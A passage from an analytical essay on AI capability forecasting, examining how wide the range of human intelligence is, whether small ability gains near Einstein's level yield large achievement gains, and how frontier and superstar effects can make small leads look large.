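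The mutation argument also weakens one argument for the steep-top hypothesis. Towards Keeperhood argued in 2024 that small changes to a mind's design can bring large changes in intelligence, because Einstein's brain was much like other physicists' brains. If Einstein mainly had fewer harmful mutations than his colleagues, the comparison shows how much small faults can lower intelligence, but not that an engineer could improve a sound design as easily.

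But the argument only removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, and is not evidence that it will cross slowly. AI Impacts suggests findings that would be more informative. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new features in the brain's architecture, such features would probably not be very hard to find. If people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, making an AI larger might also bring big gains.

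### Where does the mouse belong?

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's evidence that programs took decades to go from mediocre to world-class play in games such as chess. In his 2017 essay, he tries several ways to reconcile the argument with the evidence. He thinks the mutation argument may well explain why people differ, but finds it incomplete because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the one between that person and Einstein.

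He next suggests that people use only a fraction of their brainpower on tasks such as chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of the game's blocks, but it does only a few operations per second however fast the computer is. Human brains may have to do chess and arithmetic in a similarly roundabout way. If so, poor players would be playing close to the worst possible level, and good players would have found a way to use more of their brainpower.

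This would make the human range wide in chess but not in tasks that evolution prepared us for. Alexander's counterexample is driving, which relies on recognising objects and coordinating movement. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had for a while remained better than the worst human drivers but worse than the best, so the human range seemed wide even for a task that suits our brains.

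Perhaps AI only appears to spend a long time at human level because its strengths and weaknesses average out. A self-driving car might have much faster reflexes than any person but cope badly with ice or with animals on the road, so its overall performance would fall somewhere among human drivers. Alexander accepts that this happens but finds it surprising that the average falls within the human range so often. One of his readers suggested that this is a selection effect, because people organise contests between humans and computers only in tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

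Another reader attributed the slow progress of early chess programs to their method, which was to search through sequences of possible moves. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to check, so exponentially faster computers brought only a steady rise in skill. Strong human players ignore most sequences because they recognise patterns. If this is right, chess programs took decades to cross the range of human ability partly because they relied on search, and a program that learned patterns as people do could cross it much faster.

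Alexander thought the best explanation of the data was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is enormous. His *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) had used an imaginary scale with rats at 10, chimps at 30, the village idiot at 60, average people at 100 and Einstein at 200. The 2017 essay considers a similar scale as a real possibility, with mice at 10, chimps at 20, the village idiot at 50, and the same scores as before for average people and Einstein. If AI took five years to rise from zero to chimp level on this second scale and kept gaining points at the same rate, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein.

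To see whether animals really are so far behind, Alexander used the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. He gave values of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. He also compared brain volumes, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 adult men and from 275 to 500 in chimps.

| Measure | Step | Ratio | Difference |
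|---|---|---|---|
| Encephalization quotient | Mouse to chimp | 5 | 2 |
| Encephalization quotient | Chimp to human | 3 | 5 |
| Brain volume | Largest chimp to smallest man in the sample | 2.1 | 550 cm³ |
| Brain volume | Smallest to largest man in the sample | 1.4 | 450 cm³ |

The step from mouse to chimp is larger than the step from chimp to human by ratio, but smaller by difference. The choice of measure also matters for brain volume. The difference in volume between the men's largest and smallest brains is almost as great as the difference between the smallest of those brains and the largest chimp brain, which led Alexander to suggest that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein might equal the gap between the village idiot and a chimp. By ratio, the gap between the men is clearly smaller. Alexander says he doesn't know whether to compare the quotients by ratio or by difference,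 and measuring brain size can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how intelligence varies with brain size, which is what is in dispute.

He also notes that most harmful mutations probably make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, so differences in volume may understate differences in intelligence. He compares humans with whales, writing that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. Once whales had a niche that rewarded size and a body plan that could grow, they evolved into giants within a few million years, and human brainpower may have evolved the same way. But the size comparison holds only for absolute differences in weight, since an elephant is just a few tonnes heavier than a bacterium but weighs many orders of magnitude more.

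AI might still cross the range of human ability quickly, even if that range is wide. Alexander finds a wide range reassuring because AI improving at a constant rate would take a long time to get through human-level common sense or scientific planning. But he also sees a worrying implication: if evolution made humans so much more intelligent than chimps in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

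### Twofold or tenfold?

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, tried to measure the range of human ability directly in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to William Stephenson's 1936 review, Wechsler collected about ninety sets of measurements, each covering between a couple of hundred and nearly 100,000 people. For each set, he ranked people in groups of a thousand, dropped the first and the last, and divided the highest remaining value by the lowest.

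Most of the ratios were small. Pulse rate varied by a factor of 1.86, the high jump by 2.02, body weight by 2.44 and card-sorting speed by 2.50. A difficult learning task gave one of the larger ratios, 3.81. The ratios tended to be larger for more complex abilities, but Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they usually believe.

Some of Wechsler's measures lack the true zero that a ratio needs. His ratio of 1.04 for body temperature would fall below 1.01 if temperature were measured from absolute zero, and his ratio of 2.30 for IQ has the same weakness. His ratios for weight, jumping and card sorting are sounder, and in these people still differ by a factor of only about 2 to 2.5.

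Stephenson's review gives as a counterexample an intelligence test taken each year by about 400 applicants to University College London. The lowest and highest scores were around 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. Each question had a time limit, so slow applicants often didn't finish it. Stephenson thought that a longer exam with more questions, taken by a wider range of people, could raise the ratio into the hundreds. He wrote that the ratio depended entirely on what one takes to be "units of amount".

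Both kinds of result can be correct. Suppose one person needs 50 seconds to solve a typical puzzle and another needs 100, so the first is twice as fast. If an exam allows 60 seconds per puzzle, the first person solves nearly all of them and the second almost none. The ratio of their scores can be arbitrarily large, even though one is only twice as fast as the other.

Shockley's tenfold differences in scientific output are consistent with Wechsler's two- to threefold differences in capacity, because research output depends on several abilities together and modest advantages multiply. Someone who is 2.5 times better at each of three such abilities will produce nearly 16 times as much. Wechsler thought that geniuses differ only slightly from other superior people in capacity, but that this leads to a vast difference in output.

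How long AI will take to cross the human range depends on how steeply its capabilities rise as well as on how wide the range is. If a machine's speed at some task doubles every year, it crosses a 2.5-fold range in 16 months and a tenfold range in three years and four months. But if its performance rises only as the 1/20th power of compute, as Forethought reports for accuracy on test data, even a 2.5-fold improvement would require about 90 million times as much compute.

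### The 2025 reassessment

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart had been "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, at least partly out of "youthful idealism". But he said that AI had still crossed it in less than 7% of its 75-year history, and had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He added that his peers had made a clear bet against him on this point, and that he had won.

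Seven percent of 75 years is a little over five years, which is faster than the decades that chess programs took but far slower than the single day in Alexander's example. The crossing would take up a much larger share of AI's history if we measured that history in computing power instead of years, because developers used far more computing power in those five years than in the previous seventy.

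Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was more critical. He considered the claim about the village idiot and Einstein the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his allies being "super wrong" about AI, and complained that they had never publicly reckoned with the mistake. Another reader objected that the 2008 essay was making a different point, that we can learn little about how much greater intelligence could become from the differences we are used to, and that recent progress in AI hasn't contradicted this.

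Shlegeris accepted the objection and said he had been sloppy. But Yudkowsky then wrote that Shlegeris had understood him correctly the first time. Yudkowsky said he had been talking about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", not about how much room there is above Einstein, and that he had been wrong. He has therefore withdrawn his forecast that AI would cross this range very quickly, at least for the current kind of AI, but still claims that minds far beyond Einstein's are possible.

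Some participants still defended the forecast for future systems. Language models learn from human text, and text by ordinary people is far easier to collect than text that would teach a model to think like a genius. So models could have reached roughly human level quickly and then slowed down, even if the range of human ability is narrow. Others thought that the models make up for limited intelligence with enormous knowledge, so a system that seems to be between the village idiot and Einstein may not yet have reached the village idiot in the sense Yudkowsky intended. If so, models haven't begun to cross the human range on his chart. But anyone who defends the forecast this way has to say in advance which system would count as the village idiot, because otherwise no rate of progress could prove the chart wrong.

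## Does a small gain in ability near genius level bring a large gain in achievement?

The width of the human range does not settle what happens at its top. The case for a steep rise there rests mostly on one physicist. The argument in *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* has four premises:

1. Einstein's brain had about the same size, design and amount of training as the brains of other leading physicists.
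2. He was therefore only a little better than they were at reasoning and at seeing deep connections.
3. He achieved far more than they did.
4. He did not get his lead by using his intelligence to make himself more intelligent.

Towards Keeperhood concludes that small differences in intelligence near Einstein's level bring large differences in achievement, and that an AI could make such a leap without improving itself.

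The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Small physical differences between brains could produce large differences in ability, and Towards Keeperhood believes they do. A footnote to the post describes human intelligence as "very heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a normal curve. But if Einstein was far more intelligent than his colleagues, then a large gain in ability brought a large gain in achievement, which is not a steep rise.

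We know that Einstein had an ordinary-looking brain and an extraordinary career, but his life doesn't show us how the two were connected. A small difference in his brain could have produced a large difference in ability, or a small difference in ability could have produced a large difference in achievement. Either way, an engineer adjusting an AI's design might see a sudden leap in results. Someone tracking the AI's ability with tests would see the leap coming only if a small change in design produced a large gain in ability.

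### How far ahead was Einstein?

In 1905, while working at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in packets (quanta), explained Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid), and published special relativity and the equation E = mc². Other physicists were much closer to some of these results than to the rest.

Other physicists came closest to matching Einstein on special relativity. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published, in nearly final form, the equations that relate the measurements of observers moving at different speeds. Henri Poincaré corrected them and presented his results on 5 June 1905, less than four weeks before Einstein's paper reached its journal. Poincaré had also stated the principle of relativity and described how to synchronise clocks with light signals. In a 1953 history of physics, the mathematician E. T. Whittaker credited the theory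 to Lorentz and Poincaré. Most later historians disagree, because both men kept the ether, the supposed medium of light waves, while Einstein derived the equations without it. Einstein wrote in 1955 that the theory had been ripe for discovery. His lead on special relativity was probably a few years at most. On Brownian motion it was about one year, since Marian Smoluchowski published an independent explanation in 1906.

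The lead was much longer for light quanta. A reader of the 2024 post objected that Max Planck, not Einstein, had explained the light that hot objects give off. Planck did publish the correct formula in 1900, deriving it by dividing the energy of vibrating charges into fixed portions. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck did not yet believe energy really comes in such portions. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light itself comes in portions, but his argument covered only the high-frequency part of the spectrum. Satyendra Nath Bose derived Planck's whole formula from light quanta in 1924, so Towards Keeperhood overstates how much Einstein's idea explained at first.

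Other physicists resisted the idea for years. When Planck and three colleagues recommended Einstein to the Prussian Academy in 1913, they asked its members not to hold light quanta against him. By 1916, Robert Millikan had experimentally confirmed Einstein's prediction about the photoelectric effect, but he still rejected the theory behind it. Most physicists accepted light quanta only after Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments of 1923. They accepted special relativity much more readily, and Planck was among its early supporters.

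Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915. The mathematician David Hilbert took up the problem after Einstein lectured on it in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and he submitted a paper on gravity on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations. Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel reported in 1997 that the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, from December, did not yet contain those equations, though part of the proofs is missing and the dispute has continued. So a brilliant newcomer could get close to the last step within months. But Einstein had spent eight years working out what the problem was, with mathematical help from Marcel Grossmann. Other physicists' theories of gravity in those years did not explain gravity by the curvature of space and time, so without Einstein the theory might have taken decades.

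Independent discovery is common in science. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such "multiples" are the normal pattern, and that many apparent exceptions occurred because one scientist published before others could finish. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton still thought genius was real. He found that at least 32 discoveries in about 400 papers by the physicist Lord Kelvin were also made by others, but that it took 30 scientists to make them all. On this account, a genius does the work of many able people, and they could have done most of it themselves.

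Merton's numbers also fit a model with no differences in ability. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three in 61, close to Merton's 179 and 51. Only one person reaches for each of 368 apples, and nobody reaches for another 368. If discovery works like this, many scientists will be the only discoverer of something important by luck. Einstein's solitary lead on light quanta is therefore weaker evidence of unique ability than it looks, although chance alone would rarely give one person several such leads.

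### The best and the second best

A commenter on the 2024 post restated the argument statistically. If intelligence follows a normal curve, the most intelligent person is probably only slightly ahead of the next. Yet one of the most intelligent people did far better than other highly intelligent people in his field. The commenter concluded that beyond some threshold, small increases in intelligence probably lead to large increases in the quality of output.

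The first step is correct. Among a million random draws from a normal curve, the best exceeds the second best by about 0.2 SD on average, or 3 IQ points. What that gap is worth depends on how much each SD of ability multiplies output:

| Factor by which one SD multiplies output | Lead of the best over the second best |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 32 | Twice as much |
| 100,000 | Ten times as much |

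If Einstein achieved ten times as much as the next physicist with only an average-sized lead in ability, achievement would have to rise implausibly steeply with ability, so it is worth looking for other explanations.

One possible explanation is that Einstein's lead was larger than average. In about 8% of such fields the best person leads by more than half an SD, and in about one in 200 the lead is more than a full SD. People discuss Einstein because he stood out, and among hundreds of fields and generations a few will contain an unusually isolated leader. If each SD of ability multiplies output by four, a leader who is one SD ahead would produce four times as much as the next best person.

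Ability might also not follow a normal curve so far from the average. The commenter who restated the argument knew of no strong theoretical reason why it should, but still gave the conclusion at least a 10% probability. IQ scores can't show whether it does, because test makers fit them to a normal curve. Suppose that ability has a true zero and that, near the top, doubling a threshold of ability halves the number of people above it. Then there is a 50% chance that the best person has more than twice the ability of the second best. That person could achieve far more than anyone else even if achievement rose only in proportion to ability.

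Measured output often has a heavy tail. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the top 1% of performers account for 4% to over 80% of total output, depending on the field. If normally distributed ability explained all of these differences, and each standard deviation of ability multiplied output by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.8 in the most equal fields and 24 in the most unequal. Even with a factor of 24, the best performer would on average produce less than twice as much as the second best. The real factors for ability must be smaller, because the measured differences also reflect luck and other things outside a person's control.

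The steep-top hypothesis requires the factor by which output multiplies with each SD of ability to increase near genius level. A constant factor, however large, is not quite enough. If output doubles with every SD, it grows by ever larger amounts and its graph bends upward, but this happens at every level of ability, not specifically near genius.

### What could make the slope steep

Towards Keeperhood credits Einstein with carrying complicated thought experiments through to the end without a mistake. This suggests a mechanism, because one mistake can ruin a long argument just as it can any other long task. The chance of getting every step right falls quickly as the argument grows:

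| Reliability per step | 3-step argument | 20-step argument | Longest argument with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 86% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 68 steps |

A physicist who is right 99% of the time at each step of an argument is only a tenth more reliable per step than one who is right 90% of the time, but is almost seven times as likely to complete a 20-step argument. On a three-step argument, the more reliable physicist is only a third more likely to succeed. This fits Einstein's reputation well, since his colleagues could have come fairly close to him in everyday work and still failed where he succeeded.

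But as with other long tasks, the steep part can come at any level of ability. The last column shows a much more regular relation. Cutting the error rate by a given factor lengthens the arguments a person can manage by about the same factor. For a steep rise to occur at Einstein's level, many important problems would need to have solutions slightly too long for the best physicists to manage.

Checking for mistakes also reduces this effect. If a physicist gets each step right 90% of the time but catches and repairs four out of five mistakes, the reliability per step is effectively 98%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12% to 67%. A group also has better odds than one person: if ten physicists work independently, each with a 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 73%. The others still have to recognise the right answer, which experiments can help them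 do.

The physicist William Shockley found tenfold differences in output between scientists in the same laboratory, and in 1957 he explained them by the way skills multiply. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. If output is the product of these eight abilities, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each will publish about 25 times as much. A 10% advantage at each would double output.

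But Shockley's model is equally steep at every level of ability. Improving all eight skills by 10% doubles the output of a mediocre researcher or a great one. An AI's output might still jump under this model if its skills are uneven. A system at 1.5 times the human level in seven skills and a tenth of the human level in the eighth would produce only 1.7 times as much as a person. Raising the weak skill to the human level would increase that to 17 times.

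Some problems might also be unsolvable for a mind below some threshold of ability, however long it tries. The limit could be how many things a person can consider at once. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. In one of Klein's examples, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism by considering inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less expert forecasters named only inflation and unemployment, and didn't build a simulation.

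The 2016 paper also uses results from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world events. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. At the end of the first year, their average error score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. A perfect score is zero, and guessing gives 0.5. The superforecasters had only a few hours a day for many questions, so the paper infers that they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others, and that small increases in the size of a simulation can greatly improve prediction.

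That inference is plausible but uncertain, because superforecasters also differed from the others in their methods, and forecasters in general did better when they worked in teams. If the slope is steep here, it is steep among good amateur forecasters, well below Einstein's level. The paper also describes factors that work against a steep slope. Small errors accumulate as people look further ahead, and some events may need exponentially more computation or data to predict.

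Total achievement can rise steadily with ability even if each problem has a threshold, a minimum ability needed to solve it. Suppose 1,000 problems have thresholds spread evenly from low to high. Equal increases in ability then make about the same number of new problems solvable. Total achievement would jump only if hundreds of thresholds lay close together, or if solving one problem made many others easier.

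Towards Keeperhood suggests that a mind at genius level goes through a "grokking cascade", quickly learning one capability after another. Grokking is when a neural network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. The post offers no direct evidence for such a cascade in people, and gives an alternative explanation, that human brains gain more from small changes than transformers do. Transformers are the networks behind current language models. One commenter pointed out that any threshold for a cascade must have been above the level of 2024's AI systems, because their progress in training was levelling off rather than accelerating.

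### What happened to children in the top 1%

The best data on the upper end of ability come from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish very able children from exceptionally able ones, because both get nearly everything right. Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam meant for students four or five years older. This spreads out their scores, as Lubinski and Benbow explain in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006). On the IQ scale, the top 1% runs from about 137 to beyond 200, more than a third of the whole range.

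The researchers have followed more than 5,000 people, partly to test whether there is a threshold beyond which more ability makes no difference. In 2005, 79 academics and administrators signed a letter in *Science* saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers. An ability threshold would make the slope flat near genius level, which is the opposite of the steep-top hypothesis.

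Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, tested whether extra ability stops mattering above a threshold, using 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1% in ability. As children, the bottom quarter of this group had averaged 455 on the SAT mathematics section, and the top quarter 620. At least 20 years later, the top quarter had more doctorates, more patents, higher incomes and more tenured posts at leading universities. In a comparison by general ability, 13.2% of the top quarter had a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. Incomes in the top 5% of the population were also more common in the top quarter (10.5%) than in the bottom quarter (4.8%).

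Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, report similar advantages in scientific and literary publications among more than 2,300 members of the study. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, which followed 1,586 people, reports that early mathematics scores predicted patents and scientific publications even among people with the same level of degree. This suggests that high scores did not help only by getting people into better graduate schools.

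These results are strong evidence against a threshold within the top 1%. A rough calculation from the patents suggests that the slope also gets steeper. On a normal curve, the average person in the bottom quarter of the top 1% is about 2.4 SD above the population's average, and the average person in the top quarter is about 3.1 SD above it. The share with a patent rises from 4.8% to 13.2% between these two groups, so each SD multiplies the chance of a patent by about four. About 1% of American adults hold a patent, which implies that each SD between the general population and the top 1% multiplies the chance by only about two.

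This apparent steepening doesn't continue at higher levels of ability. The average member of the top 1 in 10,000 is about 4 SD above average, so if the patent rate kept rising fourfold per SD, more than 40% of them would have a patent. In the study 15% did, as did 9% in a similar programme at Duke University. Some of them qualified by verbal ability and had little reason to invent anything, but even among those who qualified by mathematics, Lubinski and Benbow found that only 19% had a patent.

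The comparison is crude because the groups differ in age at follow-up and in how the researchers selected them. The study also recruited extra children from the extreme top, which probably puts the two quarters further apart than the normal curve implies and makes the true factor smaller than four. More ability keeps helping up to the top 1 in 10,000, but these data show no sign of an explosive rise in achievement.

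They also can't fully test the Einstein argument, because they record whether each person has a patent, so one minor patent counts as much as a revolution in physics. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) reports that its 2,409 participants had produced 817 patents and 93 books, and that one had won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Only 18 held tenure-track posts in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at a top-50 university. Their mathematics scores at age 12 or 13 had averaged 697, compared with 575 for people who stopped at a bachelor's or master's degree in the same subjects. There are too few people at the top to estimate how achievement changes between one-in-a-million and one-in-ten-million ability.

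*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed research on whether the link between intelligence and creativity weakens above a certain level. Larger studies generally found no such plateau, and neither did J. P. Guilford, the psychologist who popularised the idea. Several studies that did find one had small samples, and they placed its start at different levels. Some researchers now propose a weaker version of the idea, in which a reasonable level of intelligence is necessary for creative achievement but doesn't guarantee it.

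### Creativity, evolution and easy discoveries

Several readers of the 2024 post accepted that Einstein was exceptional but doubted that his intelligence was the reason. One thought he was not much better at mathematics than the average physicist, and that his advantage was imagining theories that didn't occur to anyone else. The same reader listed other traits that help people make breakthroughs, such as a taste for risky and unfashionable problems, distrust of established doctrine, and enough humility to drop an idea that isn't working.

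Research supports at least part of this. Wai and Brown cite a correlation of about 0.25 between tests of intelligence and tests of divergent thinking, which ask people for many original ideas. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to about 0.40, so the two are related but far from identical. Intelligence correlates with creative achievement in science at only 0.19, so it accounts for less than 4% of the differences between people, although most of these studies relied on self-reported achievements.

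Career data point the same way. Lubinski and Benbow compared people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on a childhood test with students at 15 of the best American graduate programmes in science and engineering. The graduate students, whom the researchers chose for reaching those programmes by their mid-twenties, were more likely to hold a patent (27% against 15%). The mix of abilities matters too. Among 563 participants, mathematics and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of creative work they had done by age 48, and spatial ability explained another 7.5%. The psychologist Lewis Terman, using an early test that relied heavily on verbal questions, rejected two boys who later won Nobel Prizes in physics, Luis Alvarez and Shockley.

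Another commenter replied that "creativity" is too vague to explain much, and that an AI with more of it would be more intelligent than Einstein in the sense that matters. That is a fair point about wording, but the objection it answers still weakens the second premise. If Einstein combined several rare traits, he may have been far ahead in the combination that physics required, even if he was only slightly ahead in each. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* similarly distinguishes a person's level of ability, which predicts how much they achieve, from their pattern of abilities, which predicts the field they achieve it in.

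Another objection is that evolution may never have adjusted human brains for abstract physics, even though small changes would have been enough, because physics did little to help our ancestors survive. One reader compared most people to a powerful language model trained to follow only a few practical kinds of instruction. Einstein would be a rare person whose brain happened to be tuned for physics. The reader also cited savants, who have an extraordinary narrow skill, as evidence that small differences in the brain can unlock abilities most of us lack.

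If this is right, we should not expect a similar windfall for AI, because developers already train it on mathematics and abstract reasoning. Another commenter supported this explanation by noting that John von Neumann, the mathematician most often mentioned beside Einstein, apparently envied Einstein's physical intuition, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's mathematical skill. Neither man was outstanding at making money or changing politics. A third person answered with a story about von Neumann correcting an expert on Byzantine history. The story shows a remarkable memory, but not the general superiority in question.

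Towards Keeperhood had anticipated a version of this objection. Perhaps evolution held back some kinds of intelligence because very reflective people had fewer children, and Einstein had unusually few of these restraints. Towards Keeperhood found this plausible but was still puzzled that Einstein was so far ahead of other leading physicists, who should also have had few restraints. Another participant noted that the evolutionary account is also worrying for AI, because a developer who adjusted an ordinary system for a task that nobody had thought to train it on could produce a large and unexpected jump.

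The last objection came from a reader who argued that if slightly greater intelligence brought enormous gains, physics should have had many more breakthroughs like Einstein's since his time. After decades of intense research by far more people, the easy discoveries have probably gone, so the same intellect would achieve less today. The reply was that many may remain, because finding them also takes a willingness to take risks and defy fashion, which universities and funders often discourage.

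Neither side has a clean test. As a field grows, the gap between the best and the second best shrinks, which makes it harder for one person to stand out. Among 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution, the average gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 among a million. The absence of a second Einstein could therefore mean that discoveries have become harder to make, or only that today's best physicist has closer rivals.

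## How much of a genius's lead comes from being ahead of everyone else?

A scientist's rivals don't change what the scientist can do, but they do change how many discoveries are left to make. The frontier effect comes from this dependence on other people's work. For any mind, human or machine:

first discoveries = problems it can solve − those among them that others have already solved

The number of problems a mind can solve is an absolute measure. Even if that number rises steadily, the number of problems it can solve that others haven't can rise suddenly.

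Suppose a field has ten problems at each level of difficulty. People have solved every problem up to level 100 and none above it. An AI can solve every problem up to its ability level, which starts at 70 and rises by ten a year. The table shows how many first discoveries the AI makes each year in this field and in two variations.

| Year | AI's ability at year's end | Even spread of problems | Harder problems scarcer | Easier problems left unsolved |
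|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 120 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 6 | 130 | 100 | 12 | 100 |

With an even spread, the AI discovers nothing for three years and then makes 100 discoveries a year. It can solve 100 more problems every year throughout, but people had already solved the ones it mastered in the first three years. A forecaster who looked only at the change in discoveries between the third and fourth years would think the AI had suddenly become far more capable.

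The same arithmetic makes small leads look enormous. A mind at level 101 can solve 1,010 problems, only 1% more than the 1,000 that others have solved, but it makes all 10 new discoveries. A mind at level 110 is only nine points higher but makes ten times as many discoveries.

If harder problems are scarcer, the AI's rate of discovery jumps when it passes the frontier and then falls. In this variation, each ten-point step above level 100 contains half as many problems as the step below it. The AI makes 50 discoveries in its first year past the frontier, 25 in the next, and never more than 100 in total, even though its ability keeps rising at the same rate.

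The last column shows what happens if people haven't solved every problem they could, because there are too few researchers to get to them all. They have solved everything below level 70, but only 90% of the problems between 70 and 80, 70% of those between 80 and 90, and 40% of those between 90 and 100. The AI starts making discoveries in the first year, and the number rises so steadily that nobody could tell from it when the AI passed the best human.

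AI's early results in mathematics partly fit this variation. Many of them answered questions posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left hundreds of open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes these answers as AI's greatest mathematical successes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had been very good at exploring "this long tail and knocking off the easiest of the problems". By then, AI had helped solve about fifty of them, and about six hundred remained open. Being first to solve a problem that few people have tried is weak evidence of superhuman ability.

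The example also gives each mind a sharp limit, which real minds don't have. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* points out that even a 1% or 5% chance of solving a hard problem can matter a great deal, because many equally able researchers can attempt it. The human frontier is therefore what a whole profession can do, which can be well beyond what any one member could do reliably.

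Machines also benefit from making many attempts, so a developer who runs thousands of copies of an AI might pass the frontier even if each copy is no more capable than a good researcher. An AI can also start afresh with a differently worded prompt, whereas people tend to repeat their mistakes from one attempt to the next. A sudden run of discoveries could therefore come from attempts becoming cheaper to run, without any change in ability.

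### Why the best earn so much more

Small leads can also bring large rewards in the labour market. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how slight differences in talent can lead to huge differences in income, which he called the superstar effect. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives two conditions for it:

1. One person's work can reach a large market.
2. Quantity can't easily make up for quality. Someone who wants to hear a particular singer won't be satisfied with two lesser ones.

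Suppose a slightly better researcher makes an AI product worth ten cents more a year to each user. With a billion users, that is $100 million a year, and a company could rationally pay a large part of it to hire the researcher. A plumber whose work was worth ten cents more to each of 500 customers would add $50. Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in American wages. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

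Economists disagree about how much the second condition matters. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that Rosen's model doesn't strictly require it. More talented people produce more in that model, which is enough to make their total earnings rise faster than their talent. Perri instead uses the condition to explain why the wage rate also rises at an increasing rate.

Both conditions seem to hold for AI research. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, postdoctoral researchers earn around $50,000 a year, while stars at the leading companies earn over $30 million, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. The stars' work reaches nearly a billion users through a handful of models. Companies also can't replace a star with more people, because limited computing power restricts how many experiments they can run.

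Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something useful from three of them, while a very good researcher learns from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all learn from the same two. The star's third insight might be worth a fortune to the company, even though the star learns from only one more experiment in ten than the others do.

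Other things also raise the pay of stars. Companies that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize will pay a lot for a small improvement in their chances. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and many manage teams. Epoch AI therefore thinks a tenfold or hundredfold pay gap doesn't have to reflect an equal gap in quality.

The cause of the pay gap matters for arguments about an intelligence explosion. If the best researcher were a hundred times better than an average one, an AI that matched the best would speed up research far more than one that matched the average. The difference could be much smaller if most of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect. Epoch AI doubts that many people who expect an explosion rely heavily on pay gaps, so its warning removes one piece of evidence without refuting their case.

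It also doesn't show that researchers are nearly equal. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure their quality, and notes that output could vary enormously if research requires many skills that multiply one another. We can conclude only that pay is a relative measure, because an employer compares each candidate with the next best person available. Copying an AI would make its talent no longer scarce. In Epoch AI's example, a thousand copies of the star would still learn from the same three experiments, and the company would gain 50% more insights than it gets from its very good researchers, however much the star used to earn.

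A small lead can still have large real effects when many people benefit from it. Without the better AI researcher, a billion people would each have had a slightly worse product, so the researcher's small lead brings both a large reward and a large benefit to others. In sport, a small lead can bring a large reward with little benefit to others. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and without him someone else would have won the gold medal in a slightly slower time.

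### What second place is worth in science

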